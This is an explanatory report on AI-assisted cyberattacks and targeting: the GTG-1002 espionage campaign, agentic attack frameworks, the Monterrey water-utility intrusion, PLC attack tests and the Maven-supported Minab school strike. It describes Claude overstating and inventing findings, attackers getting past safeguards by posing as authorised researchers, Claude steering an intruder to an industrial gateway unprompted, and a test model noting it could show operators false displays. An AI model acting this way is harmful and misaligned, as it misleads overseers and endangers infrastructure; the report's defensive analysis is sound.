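At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a request to find vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. But defenders routinely make such requests. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, when commercial models refused to help it analyse the attack on its own servers.

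Looking for patterns across many requests and accounts is more promising, and this is roughly how Anthropic caught the group. The sustained activity set off one of its automated detection systems, and people then investigated. Graham said this happened within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Two weeks is a long time when a break-in takes a few hours, but the group had hidden where its traffic came from, which made the accounts harder to connect.

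### Invented findings

Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and "critical discoveries" that were already public. The operators therefore had to check every result, which Graham said made the operation less effective. Replit's agent had the same weakness when it wrongly told Jason Lemkin that he couldn't recover his database.

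It isn't clear how much Claude's inventions hindered the group. Anthropic doesn't publish how often Claude invented something, or whether this caused any of the failed intrusions. Some inventions probably did the group little harm, since a false password fails the first time anyone tries it. A mistaken judgement about which stolen files matter is harder to spot. Anthropic has evidence that the group handed its access to other teams, so errors in Claude's notes may have misled them too.

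In November 2025 Anthropic described these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks, but eight months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them.

### The researchers' objections

Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's report, and their most serious complaint was its lack of evidence. Companies that disclose an attack usually publish indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that others can search for in their own records. Anthropic published none. One consultant, quoted by The Stack, called the report "90% Flex 10% Value" and complained that it gave no hint of why Anthropic blamed China.

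Graham answered part of this in testimony a month later. He said Anthropic had shared the indicators with partners, including other AI developers. He also gave three reasons for blaming China: the network the group used to hide its traffic, its choice of targets, and the operators' schedule, which followed Chinese working hours, lunch breaks and national holidays. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry had said China does not support hacking.

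These grounds are reasonable but circumstantial, and someone who wanted to frame China could imitate the working hours. Sharing the indicators privately helps the partners, but independent researchers still can't check the account, so the complaint about evidence stands.

Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some researchers saw the announcement as marketing, since an account of how well a model hacks also advertises the model. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told Senator Chris Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written to suit them. LeCun wasn't neutral either, since he worked for a competitor. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude frequently overstated its findings, and it described how the group got round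 its safeguards. These unflattering details make pure advertising a less convincing explanation, though the company may still have told the story in the most dramatic way.

The researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Anthropic largely agrees. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers also use, and Graham listed the lack of new techniques as one of the campaign's limits. Anthropic does consider it new that an AI coordinated these tools with so little supervision.

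Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, doubted even that. He refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could, and asked why the models gave them what they wanted 90% of the time. He seems to have misread the figure, which is the share of the work Claude did, not how often it succeeded. Claude evidently failed a lot, since only a handful of about 30 attempts succeeded.

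Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, reported a more careful doubt, that the actual role of AI in the attacks was unclear. It remains somewhat unclear for this campaign, because nobody outside Anthropic has published an independent reconstruction. But the broader doubt, that AI agents could do this kind of work at all, has become harder to defend.

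### The method spreads

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the way GTG-1002 worked had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including criminals, state spies and a politically motivated hacker using stolen access keys. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had its agents automatically rebuild its hacking tools whenever a security product detected them. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

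An attacker no longer has to build a framework like GTG-1002's, because free ones do much the same job. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) names ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. The agency has "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

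This evidence is valuable because CISA doesn't sell an AI model, but it lacks detail. As MeriTalk points out, the alert doesn't give the number of incidents or name the agencies. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. It is also unclear from the alert whether intruders at infrastructure operators got beyond office computers to the controllers that run physical equipment.

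Greig lists breaches that US government bodies, including the departments of Defense, Treasury and Justice, disclosed in the same weeks, but the article doesn't establish which breaches involved AI tools. Firms that help companies recover from break-ins told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, but that figure covers breaches of every kind.

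### Speed and scale

CISA stresses that the frameworks let attackers work faster, go after more organisations and try more ways into each one, but don't change their tactics or the weaknesses they look for. Familiar defences therefore still work. CISA recommends installing security updates promptly, taking unnecessary systems off the internet, using logins that a fake website can't capture, giving accounts as little access as possible and dividing networks so that an intruder in one part can't reach the rest.

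Greater scale can still do a lot of damage. If an attacker's success rate stays the same, attacking ten times as many targets produces about ten times as many victims. The kind of victim may change too. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers used to be scarce and so focused on valuable targets, while everybody else faced only crude automated scans. An agent costs little to run, so it can study a small company's old web pages and forgotten software as patiently as a human expert would study a bank's. Roth therefore wants organisations to remove any system or feature they can't justify keeping.

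Faster attacks mainly hurt defenders who need a person to decide something. Canadian officials, cited by Greig, dealt with incidents in which attackers went from selecting a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours. Some intrusions now go from the first foothold to data theft in minutes, according to Help Net Security. Roth notes that an alert can arrive in seconds, while deciding to take a live system offline can take an hour. CISA recommends settling that decision beforehand by naming who may act and by agreeing and testing the steps they will take. The FBI followed the alert on 1 December with Countershift, a six-step approach meant partly to speed up response and reporting, according to Zurier (2026) in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*.

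The frameworks' haste also makes them easier to notice, because they produce bursts of activity that monitoring can pick up. Ireland's cybersecurity agency also expects them to run into decoys that defenders set up to attract intruders. The defenders' advantage may be temporary, since the Russian-linked group's self-repairing tools show that attackers can also use agents to avoid detection.

CISA's claim that the weaknesses stay the same may already need qualifying. Amazon reported in November that Chinese hackers had used Cairn while breaching several Asian universities and had allegedly discovered a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. If Amazon is right, prompt updates would not have stopped that part of the attack, although dividing the network might have limited it. This one reported case is a reason not to rely on updates alone, though it doesn't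 contradict CISA's description of the incidents it has handled.

The frameworks also lower the skill an attacker needs. The FBI warned in November that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once. This makes attacks harder to trace, because investigators can no longer treat a sophisticated operation as a sign that a state is behind it.

Anthropic could see what GTG-1002 was doing only because the group used Claude. Graham told Congress that if Chinese developers matched American models, attackers could use the Chinese models instead, and "we simply won't see the attacks coming." He was arguing for limits on chip exports to China, which would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. Still, he's right about the loss of visibility, because a developer can't monitor or ban someone who runs another company's model on their own machines.

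## Intruders use commercial AI models against a water utility

In January 2026 an intruder in the office network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, used commercial AI models to look for a way into the systems that control the water. The intruder had not been looking for those systems until Claude pointed them out. The attempt failed, and nobody has publicly identified the intruder.

### Office computers and control systems

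A water utility has two sets of computers. Its information technology (IT) handles email, bills and customer records. Its operational technology (OT) runs the wells, pumps, water towers and sewage lift stations. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of this work. Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers* (2026) describes them as small industrial computers that open valves and run pumps. Staff monitor and control them through supervisory software called SCADA.

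An intruder in a water utility's IT systems can steal data or stop billing, while one in its operational technology (OT) can reduce a town's water pressure or change how much chlorine goes into the water.

OT is also harder to maintain. An office can usually install a security update overnight and undo it if something breaks, but a pumping station has to keep running, and even testing an update there may interrupt the service. Unexpected data traffic can also make industrial equipment malfunction. Even a failed attack could therefore disrupt a plant, as Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) points out.

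For these reasons utilities try to keep the two networks apart. Intruders often get in through the office side, where people open emails and visit websites. If no route leads from there to the controllers, an intruder with a stolen office password can't open a valve. But complete separation is rare, because managers want readings from the plant for planning and reports. The usual compromise is a buffer zone between the networks, so that no office computer communicates directly with a controller. Some operators also install one-way gateways, which let readings out but no commands in, since any other connection is a possible way in for intruders.

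### The Monterrey intrusion

The attack on the utility was part of a much larger campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. In late February, Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, recovered a large collection of material from the campaign. The haul included 195 million identities and tax records, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. SC Media notes that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach.

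Gambit asked Dragos, an American industrial security company, to examine the part that concerned the utility. *AI in the Breach* describes what Dragos found in more than 350 artefacts, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. This evidence is more direct than what the public has for the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, because two companies that don't make the models examined the attacker's own tools, while nearly all the public evidence on GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic. The scripts are less informative about what happened on the utility's side.

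The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion, write the tools, and correct them when something didn't work. OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and turned it into structured reports in Spanish. The main tool Claude wrote was a 17,000-line program that it named "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR". Its 49 modules handled tasks such as collecting credentials and moving from one machine to the next, but they relied on publicly available methods.

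The safeguards did not stop the attacker for long, who presented the wider campaign as a hunt for security bugs. When Claude flagged requests to delete logs and command history, the attacker got past the objection by posing as an authorised security researcher. GTG-1002's operators had used a similar cover story. Anthropic has since banned the accounts, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*.

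### An industrial gateway nobody had asked about

Once inside the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running vNode, a product that passes data between industrial equipment and office systems and lets staff monitor and control the equipment through a web page. Claude recognised what the server was for, rated it a high-value target because of its link to critical national infrastructure, and recommended attacking it. The attacker had not asked Claude to look for industrial systems, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker knew much about them.

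Claude did more than it was explicitly asked to do, but probably not more than the attacker wanted, since the survey was presumably meant to find useful targets. The case is therefore misuse rather than unexpected behaviour. It still differs from GTG-1002's campaign, in which people chose the targets. In Monterrey a person chose the utility, and Claude suggested the most dangerous thing to attack inside it.

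The gateway's login page asked for a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation and listed likely passwords, some factory defaults and others based on the victim. It then ran two rounds of automated guesses, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. None of the guesses worked, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any control system or could see how the plant was running.

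The attempt failed because the right password wasn't on the list. If the utility had kept the factory default, the list would probably have contained it. It is less clear what would have happened next. The attacker would have had a page for monitoring and controlling equipment, but would still have needed to work out which changes would do damage.

The OECD's incident monitor classes the event as an AI incident rather than a hazard. According to an AI-written note in OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility*, the theft of government data was real harm, even though the attempt on the control systems failed. That attempt on its own would be a hazard. The harm at Monterrey was therefore to data, even if the event is counted as an attack on water infrastructure.

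### What AI changed

Dragos concluded that the attacker used no new techniques and that the models contributed nothing new specific to industrial systems. The models made the attack faster, and CISA later reported the same effect from the free attack frameworks. Claude wrote, tested and rewrote tools in hours, where a person would have needed days or weeks, and it identified the industrial gateway within hours of the attacker getting into the office network.

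The other change is that a wider range of intruders might try such an attack. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* notes that "there are far more IT adversaries than OT adversaries." An ordinary data thief might once have gone past the vNode server without knowing what it was, but a capable model can explain it and suggest a way in. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from the body that shares security warnings among water companies, draws the same conclusion.

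This matters because attackers' ignorance has protected a lot of machinery. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder who forced open valves in an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system, flooding the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroying them. Sending the commands was easy, but somebody had to know that those valve positions would wreck those compressors. The article also describes ZionSiphon, a malicious program aimed at Israeli water plants. The part that would have operated the equipment was never finished, and a logic error made the program delete itself.

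The Monterrey attack shows that a model can supply some of the missing knowledge. Claude identified an industrial gateway and its importance. But damaging a particular pump takes far more knowledge than recognising a login page, and the attack ended before anyone could find out whether Claude could help with that too.

Dragos argues that firewalls, separate networks and better passwords are necessary but increasingly insufficient, and that utilities also need to detect intruders inside their control networks. Dragos sells that kind of detection, so it has an interest in the subject looking urgent. The advice may be right, but the Monterrey intrusion is mixed evidence for it. Prevention had failed in the office network, but a password stopped the attacker at the gateway.

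However, Dragos passed up an obvious chance to exaggerate. It wrote in May that some public discussion had amplified fear and hype, and that it was not seeing autonomous AI attacks on industrial systems in its investigations. The attack on Hugging Face came two months later, but it involved ordinary servers and no industrial equipment.

### The warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026 the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the US Department of Energy and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water, published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. The S7 series is a widely used family of controllers.

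The agencies state as fact that attackers are using AI to write scripts against these controllers in the United States and disguising the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. The attackers use public services that scan the internet for connected devices to find controllers with outdated software, default passwords or no password. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory. The most affected sectors are manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

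The agencies are less certain about the purpose. They assess that the activity is *likely* long-term reconnaissance, in which attackers refine their methods on particular models of controller and prepare to cause disruption later. Some headlines went further. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* describes attacks at an unprecedented scale, but the agencies give no number of attacks. George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI reads the advisory as mainly about reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks, which seems correct. But the attackers have written data to controllers as well as reading it, and a careless change to a working controller can do harm even if it was only a test.

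The agencies do not name the attackers, the victims or the AI model. They also do not explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts, or say whether any plant suffered physical effects. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether one group or several were responsible, or whether an AI company could help by banning accounts.

The scripts in the advisory target a different make of controller from the one involved in attacks on American water systems a few weeks earlier. In late July, intruders hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, and the FBI received reports from at least seven states. The FBI identified the controllers in those attacks as Allen-Bradley MicroLogix models, according to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) discusses the advisory and the attacks together and notes that the scripts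 target a kind of device that played a key role in the water attacks, which is true of PLCs in general.

No source shows that AI was used in the water attacks. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reported in October that nobody had publicly attributed any of them to AI. The same attackers could still be behind the water attacks and the Siemens scripts, since the five agencies say that attackers are targeting more than Siemens devices. CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* reported that officials were investigating whether Iranian hackers, or somebody posing as them, were behind the Minnesota attacks. Identifying those attackers wouldn't establish who wrote the Siemens scripts.

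### Frenos tests ten models on attack plans

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a study of how well AI models can plan attacks on water and power systems. Frenos reported that three leading models produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts.

Frenos ran 16,980 tests on ten models. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* divides these into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 runs in a simulator. The 90% in the title refers to the complete plans. For each of these, the researchers gave the model the target, the attacker's existing access, the available actions and the goal. The model had to put the actions in a workable order, and the researchers checked whether the plan would reach the goal in the simulation.

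Six of the models were frontier models, the most capable on the market, and four were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Frenos did not name them. Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* gives the scores.

| Models | Complete plans that worked |
|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Other three frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
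| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Three of the six frontier models failed at least two-thirds of the time, and a model that anyone can download did better than all three. A success rate of about one in three is also more useful to an attacker than it sounds. If each attempt were independent, a model that succeeds 36.2% of the time would produce at least one working plan in three tries about 74% of the time. The attacker would still have to work out which of the three plans would work, and without a good simulator could do so only by trying them on the plant.

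Frenos reports *coverage*, the share of attack routes on which a model succeeded at least once, separately from *consistency*, the share of attempts that succeeded. Coverage matters more to an attacker who can rehearse, but the first mistake in a live control room may alert the staff, so consistency matters more there.

### Why a plan is not an attack

The models in the Frenos study did not have to find a target, get into its network or discover what equipment it had, as an attacker normally would. They also never had to carry out their plans on real machines. Some skipped necessary steps or assumed privileges they didn't have. A simulator reveals such an error without consequence, but in a real plant the error may stop the attack.

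In Monterrey, for example, Claude's plan to guess the gateway's password was sensible and would have succeeded in a simulator that allowed for a weak password. It failed because the real password wasn't weak enough.

Other laboratory tests have gone further than Frenos's. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, built a test version of a factory with real controllers, sensors and a robotic arm. It told frontier models only the boundaries of the networks and gave them no documents about the equipment. Help Net Security reports that the models met all eight goals Booz Allen had set, and in the last test took control of the arm and moved it. One run took just over 16 minutes to get from breaking through the outer defences to acting inside the control zone. In another, a model noted that it could send real commands to the controllers while showing the operators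 false displays.

That removes one objection to the Frenos result, because these models had to find the equipment themselves and then act on it. Other objections remain. People approved each physical action in advance, as the test's rules required. The models relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own methods of communication, so a plant that had changed its passwords would have been harder to attack. Some defences also slowed the models down, such as a controller that at first rejected a stop command, but the models often found another way.

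In another test, researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an attack on one controller to work on a related one. They succeeded after eight and a half hours and about $536 in usage fees, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. Claude spent much of that time on false leads, and the researchers repeatedly had to redirect it. Forescout's attack exploited a flaw deep in a device's software, whereas Booz Allen's models could often just log in. The two tests suggest that AI is already good at exploiting badly protected equipment but still needs expert help with some of the harder targets.

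Neither Frenos nor Booz Allen measured how often such attacks would succeed against working utilities, so 90% is not an estimate of that rate.

Sources also disagree about how soon freely available models will catch up. Infobae reports the research as showing that these models will eventually make such attacks easier. Key4biz objects that the study doesn't establish when an open-weight model will match the best commercial ones, or even that this is inevitable. Key4biz is right about what the study measured, though open-weight models are likely to keep improving steadily. Their catching up would matter for cases like Monterrey, because a ban like Anthropic's has no effect on a downloaded model.

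### Defences

Most of the recommended measures are ones CISA already advises for defending against AI-assisted attacks generally. For controllers, the five agencies add that operators should keep a full list of the devices they own and set a password on each. They single out operators who depend on outside contractors, because a contractor may have set up remote access that the operator doesn't know about. They also recommend watching for signs of an intruder, such as a controller receiving commands at odd hours or from a computer that engineers don't use.

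The Minnesota attacks show why operators should also be able to work without the computers. In South St. Paul, staff switched to manual operation and the water kept flowing. In the small city of Braham, the attack shut down the well and treatment plant, and workers restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes. The city's water tower normally holds about two days' supply, so residents did not lose water. Manual operation works equally well whether or not the attacker uses an AI model, provided enough staff know how to do it.

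Money and politics are the main obstacles. Many utilities are small and have few people to do this work. Under President Biden, the EPA tried to require basic cybersecurity measures at water utilities, but withdrew the requirement after states and industry groups challenged it in court, Axios reports. Viakoo's vice president, John Gallagher, told Axios that attackers will always be faster while defence depends on annual budgets and multi-year legislation. His company sells automated security and so has an interest in making this argument, but a utility that needs a year to fund a new firewall does have a problem if an intruder can find its control systems in an afternoon.

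## AI-supported targeting and the strike on a school in Minab

Armed forces deliberately use AI to find targets, whereas in Monterrey an AI model pointed an intruder towards one that nobody had asked it to find. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American officers prepared their targets with a program called the Maven Smart System. That day two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

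The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has investigated the strike but has not published its report. Most of what the public knows about the inquiry comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times also ran their account, as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, disputes the officials' account.

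### What Maven does and where people decide

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the software, developed algorithms that recognise people and vehicles in images and video from drones and other sensors. As Shabibi (2026) explains in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, the Pentagon also wanted a single tool to combine all the programme's information. Palantir supplied that tool after Google left the project in 2018 following protests.

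The Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data inputs, and commanders use it for everything from choosing targets to directing operations. It also included Anthropic's Claude model, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, according to earlier reports cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

A target goes through stages that the military calls the kill chain. Intelligence analysts and imagery specialists work out what is at a site. Lawyers also take part, as do targeteers, who prepare targets for attack. A commander then decides whether to strike, and a crew launches the weapon. Maven is used between the first intelligence and the later reviews.

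Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack. He has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Nothing public contradicts him. But Maven affects which sites reach the commander, in what order and with what information, so a commander who is free to reject a target may still see no reason to.

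### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In past conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how each served the operation's aims. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that tasks which used to take 50 people two weeks now take one person four hours, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. With 40-hour weeks, that is a reduction from 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar's company sells the product, and he didn't say how much of the saved time had been spent on checks, but even a much smaller saving would let a command handle more targets.

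US strikes in Iran continued after the first day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, puts their number at 13,500 and says Maven supported almost all of them. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status.

### The strike and the dead

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military. The Guard's naval base was still less than 100 yards away. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

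Experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the missiles' intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They ruled out collateral damage from an attack on the neighbouring base.

Nobody has produced a final count of the dead. The UN experts put the toll at 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), an article on an international law blog, says at least 156 died. Iranian state media reported 168, a number the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, repeated in March as "a reported 168" in OHCHR's *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026). Also in March, The New Region's *Iranian FM says Minab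 school strike deliberate, calculated* (2026) gave a toll of 175 or more.

The higher figures date from the first weeks, when counts are usually least reliable, so the true number is probably nearer 157. The sources differ much less on the number of children killed, which Bloomberg and the UN experts both put at 123. Bloomberg describes the strike as the deadliest American targeting error of this century for children.

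### How an old record survived

The officials described an accumulation of small failures rather than a single catastrophic decision. The first was that the military's main target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

An analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The targeting system centres on MIDB, a database from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The Minab entry was therefore probably not the only outdated one.

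NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is puzzling, because images from about 2019 should have shown the pitch and painted walls that were visible in 2018. The images may have been older than reported or too coarse to show such details. They may also have shown the school without anyone looking closely enough to notice, in which case newer images would not have helped.

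The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first blow, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. According to the officials, this left less time to finalise targets.

After a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent civilian harm. Before the Minab strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of them, cutting their staff by roughly 90% to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team shrank from ten members to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site, which the officials attribute partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the teams out of the planning.

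Such a review was optional but had become routine. It includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target. The school operated openly, so a reviewer with enough time would have had a fair chance of finding it. But Bloomberg's account leaves it unclear whether the review would have raised questions about the site.

Finally, some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is not clear.

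The outdated entry put the school on the list, and the other failures were missed chances to take it off. The entry would have been just as wrong without AI, and a rushed human planner could have copied it into a list by hand. If the officials are right, Maven sped up the process and gave people a reason to think that a person or a system had already checked the target.

### Did AI propose the school?

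People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the military entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and that it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. On this account, a person or a system other than Maven supplied the school as a possible target, and Maven, or people working with it, then gave it higher priority.

The stronger reading of "AI proposed the target" is that an algorithm looked at the building and judged it to be military. No public evidence supports this. No official has explained which part of Maven produced the recommendation, whether Claude was involved, or whether the screen showed how old the information was. If the screen did show the date, a user who ignored it would bear much more of the responsibility.

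Little more is known about how targets were checked. US doctrine provides for target vetting, an optional check of whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. One former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Centcom reviewed targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Centcom started the vetting process. If vetting took place and the school passed, the check itself failed, which is a worse problem than a skipped step.

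Palantir rejects the criticism. A spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. In an interview with CBS News, Sankar said that Bloomberg's reporting was wrong and that human error was the likely cause, though he also said people should wait for the final investigation. He argues that AI makes safety checks more consistent and does not select targets by itself.

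Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts confirmed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them. Both sides could therefore be right, because Palantir may never have promised to catch bad intelligence and Centcom staff may have assumed that it would.

Palantir then built new functions that review the underlying intelligence again, look for reasons to disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. They have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. The Centcom staff had expected Maven to do something close to this all along. The addition suggests that the check was feasible and that Maven had lacked it or had a weaker version, though it isn't an admission of fault.

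Livingstone relays a report by the news site Semafor in which former officials also blamed human failures and outdated information, not AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work. His view carries some weight because he was criticising the institution he served. In October, while the inquiry's findings were still secret, David Petraeus, another retired general, said he believed a person made the final call.

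Palantir has a commercial interest in defending its product, and officials may prefer to blame software or Hegseth's staff cuts for a decision that their own command made. Publishing the inquiry's report would settle much of the dispute. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until at least after the November elections, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. Both houses of Congress have draft provisions that would force the Pentagon to hand over the report. In late November, Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) still described the case as unresolved.

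### The UN mission's finding

The UN experts on the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published their report on 17 September. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Under the laws of war, even a precisely aimed attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective. The mission did not have the Pentagon's findings, and the United States had not answered its requests for information.

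The mission thought the failure to verify the target was more than negligence. It wrote that the United States struck while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly about that risk. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* also reports the mission's finding that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. An outdated database alone does not easily explain this, since a commander's whereabouts is recent information. Planners may have had such a report and accepted it more readily because the database already listed the site as a military facility.

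The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and the State Department dismissed the Human Rights Council as biased. The Opinio Juris article raises a more interesting objection. It calls the American and Israeli attack on Iran a crime of aggression and says the United States undoubtedly committed war crimes in the conflict, but finds the mission's analysis of this strike unconvincing.

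Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, maintains that the strike was deliberate, which would mean it was not an accident. President Trump, who had earlier suggested that Iran was to blame, said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. The mission's finding of recklessness lies between these positions. A reckless strike could still be called an accident, because people can cause harm they didn't intend by taking a risk they knew about. Whether AI contributed enough to call it an AI accident depends on the findings of the unpublished inquiry.

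### Automation bias

The expectation that Maven would catch bad data looks like automation bias, which can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the system hasn't flagged it. By the officials' account, Centcom staff may have made both mistakes, since they accepted Maven's recommendation and treated the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound.

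Trusting a machine can be reasonable, because a tool saves no time if its user repeats all its work, and a tool that has been right a thousand times deserves some confidence. But people make a mistake when they trust it for something it doesn't do. If Palantir is right that Maven had no responsibility for finding deficient intelligence, then the lack of a warning from Maven was no evidence that the intelligence about Minab was sound, just as a quiet smoke alarm doesn't show that a house is free of carbon monoxide.

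A combined display may make this mistake more likely. When a program merges more than 150 sources into one picture, an entry that nobody has corrected for a decade can look as current as that morning's drone video. Shorter deadlines make the problem worse, because looking up the original image is usually the first step people skip when they are rushed.

Adding reviewers does not always prevent errors. In the British English test scandal, two people had to agree that a result was invalid, but both started from the same software output. A kill chain with many human stages has the same weakness if every stage relies on the same incorrect entry.

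A 2019 strike in Syria shows a different danger, that software can correctly detect a vehicle without establishing who is in it. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's algorithms detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi describes the men inside as farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It isn't public how much the commander relied on the detection or what else he knew, so this may or may not have been automation bias.

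### Why more targets mean more mistakes

Suppose 0.5% of the targets a military approves are wrong, so that one in 200 is really a school, a clinic or somebody's house. On average, 100 targets would produce 0.5 wrong strikes, and 1,000 would produce 5. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike is about 39% with 100 targets and over 99% with 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody outside the Pentagon knows the real error rate in Iran.

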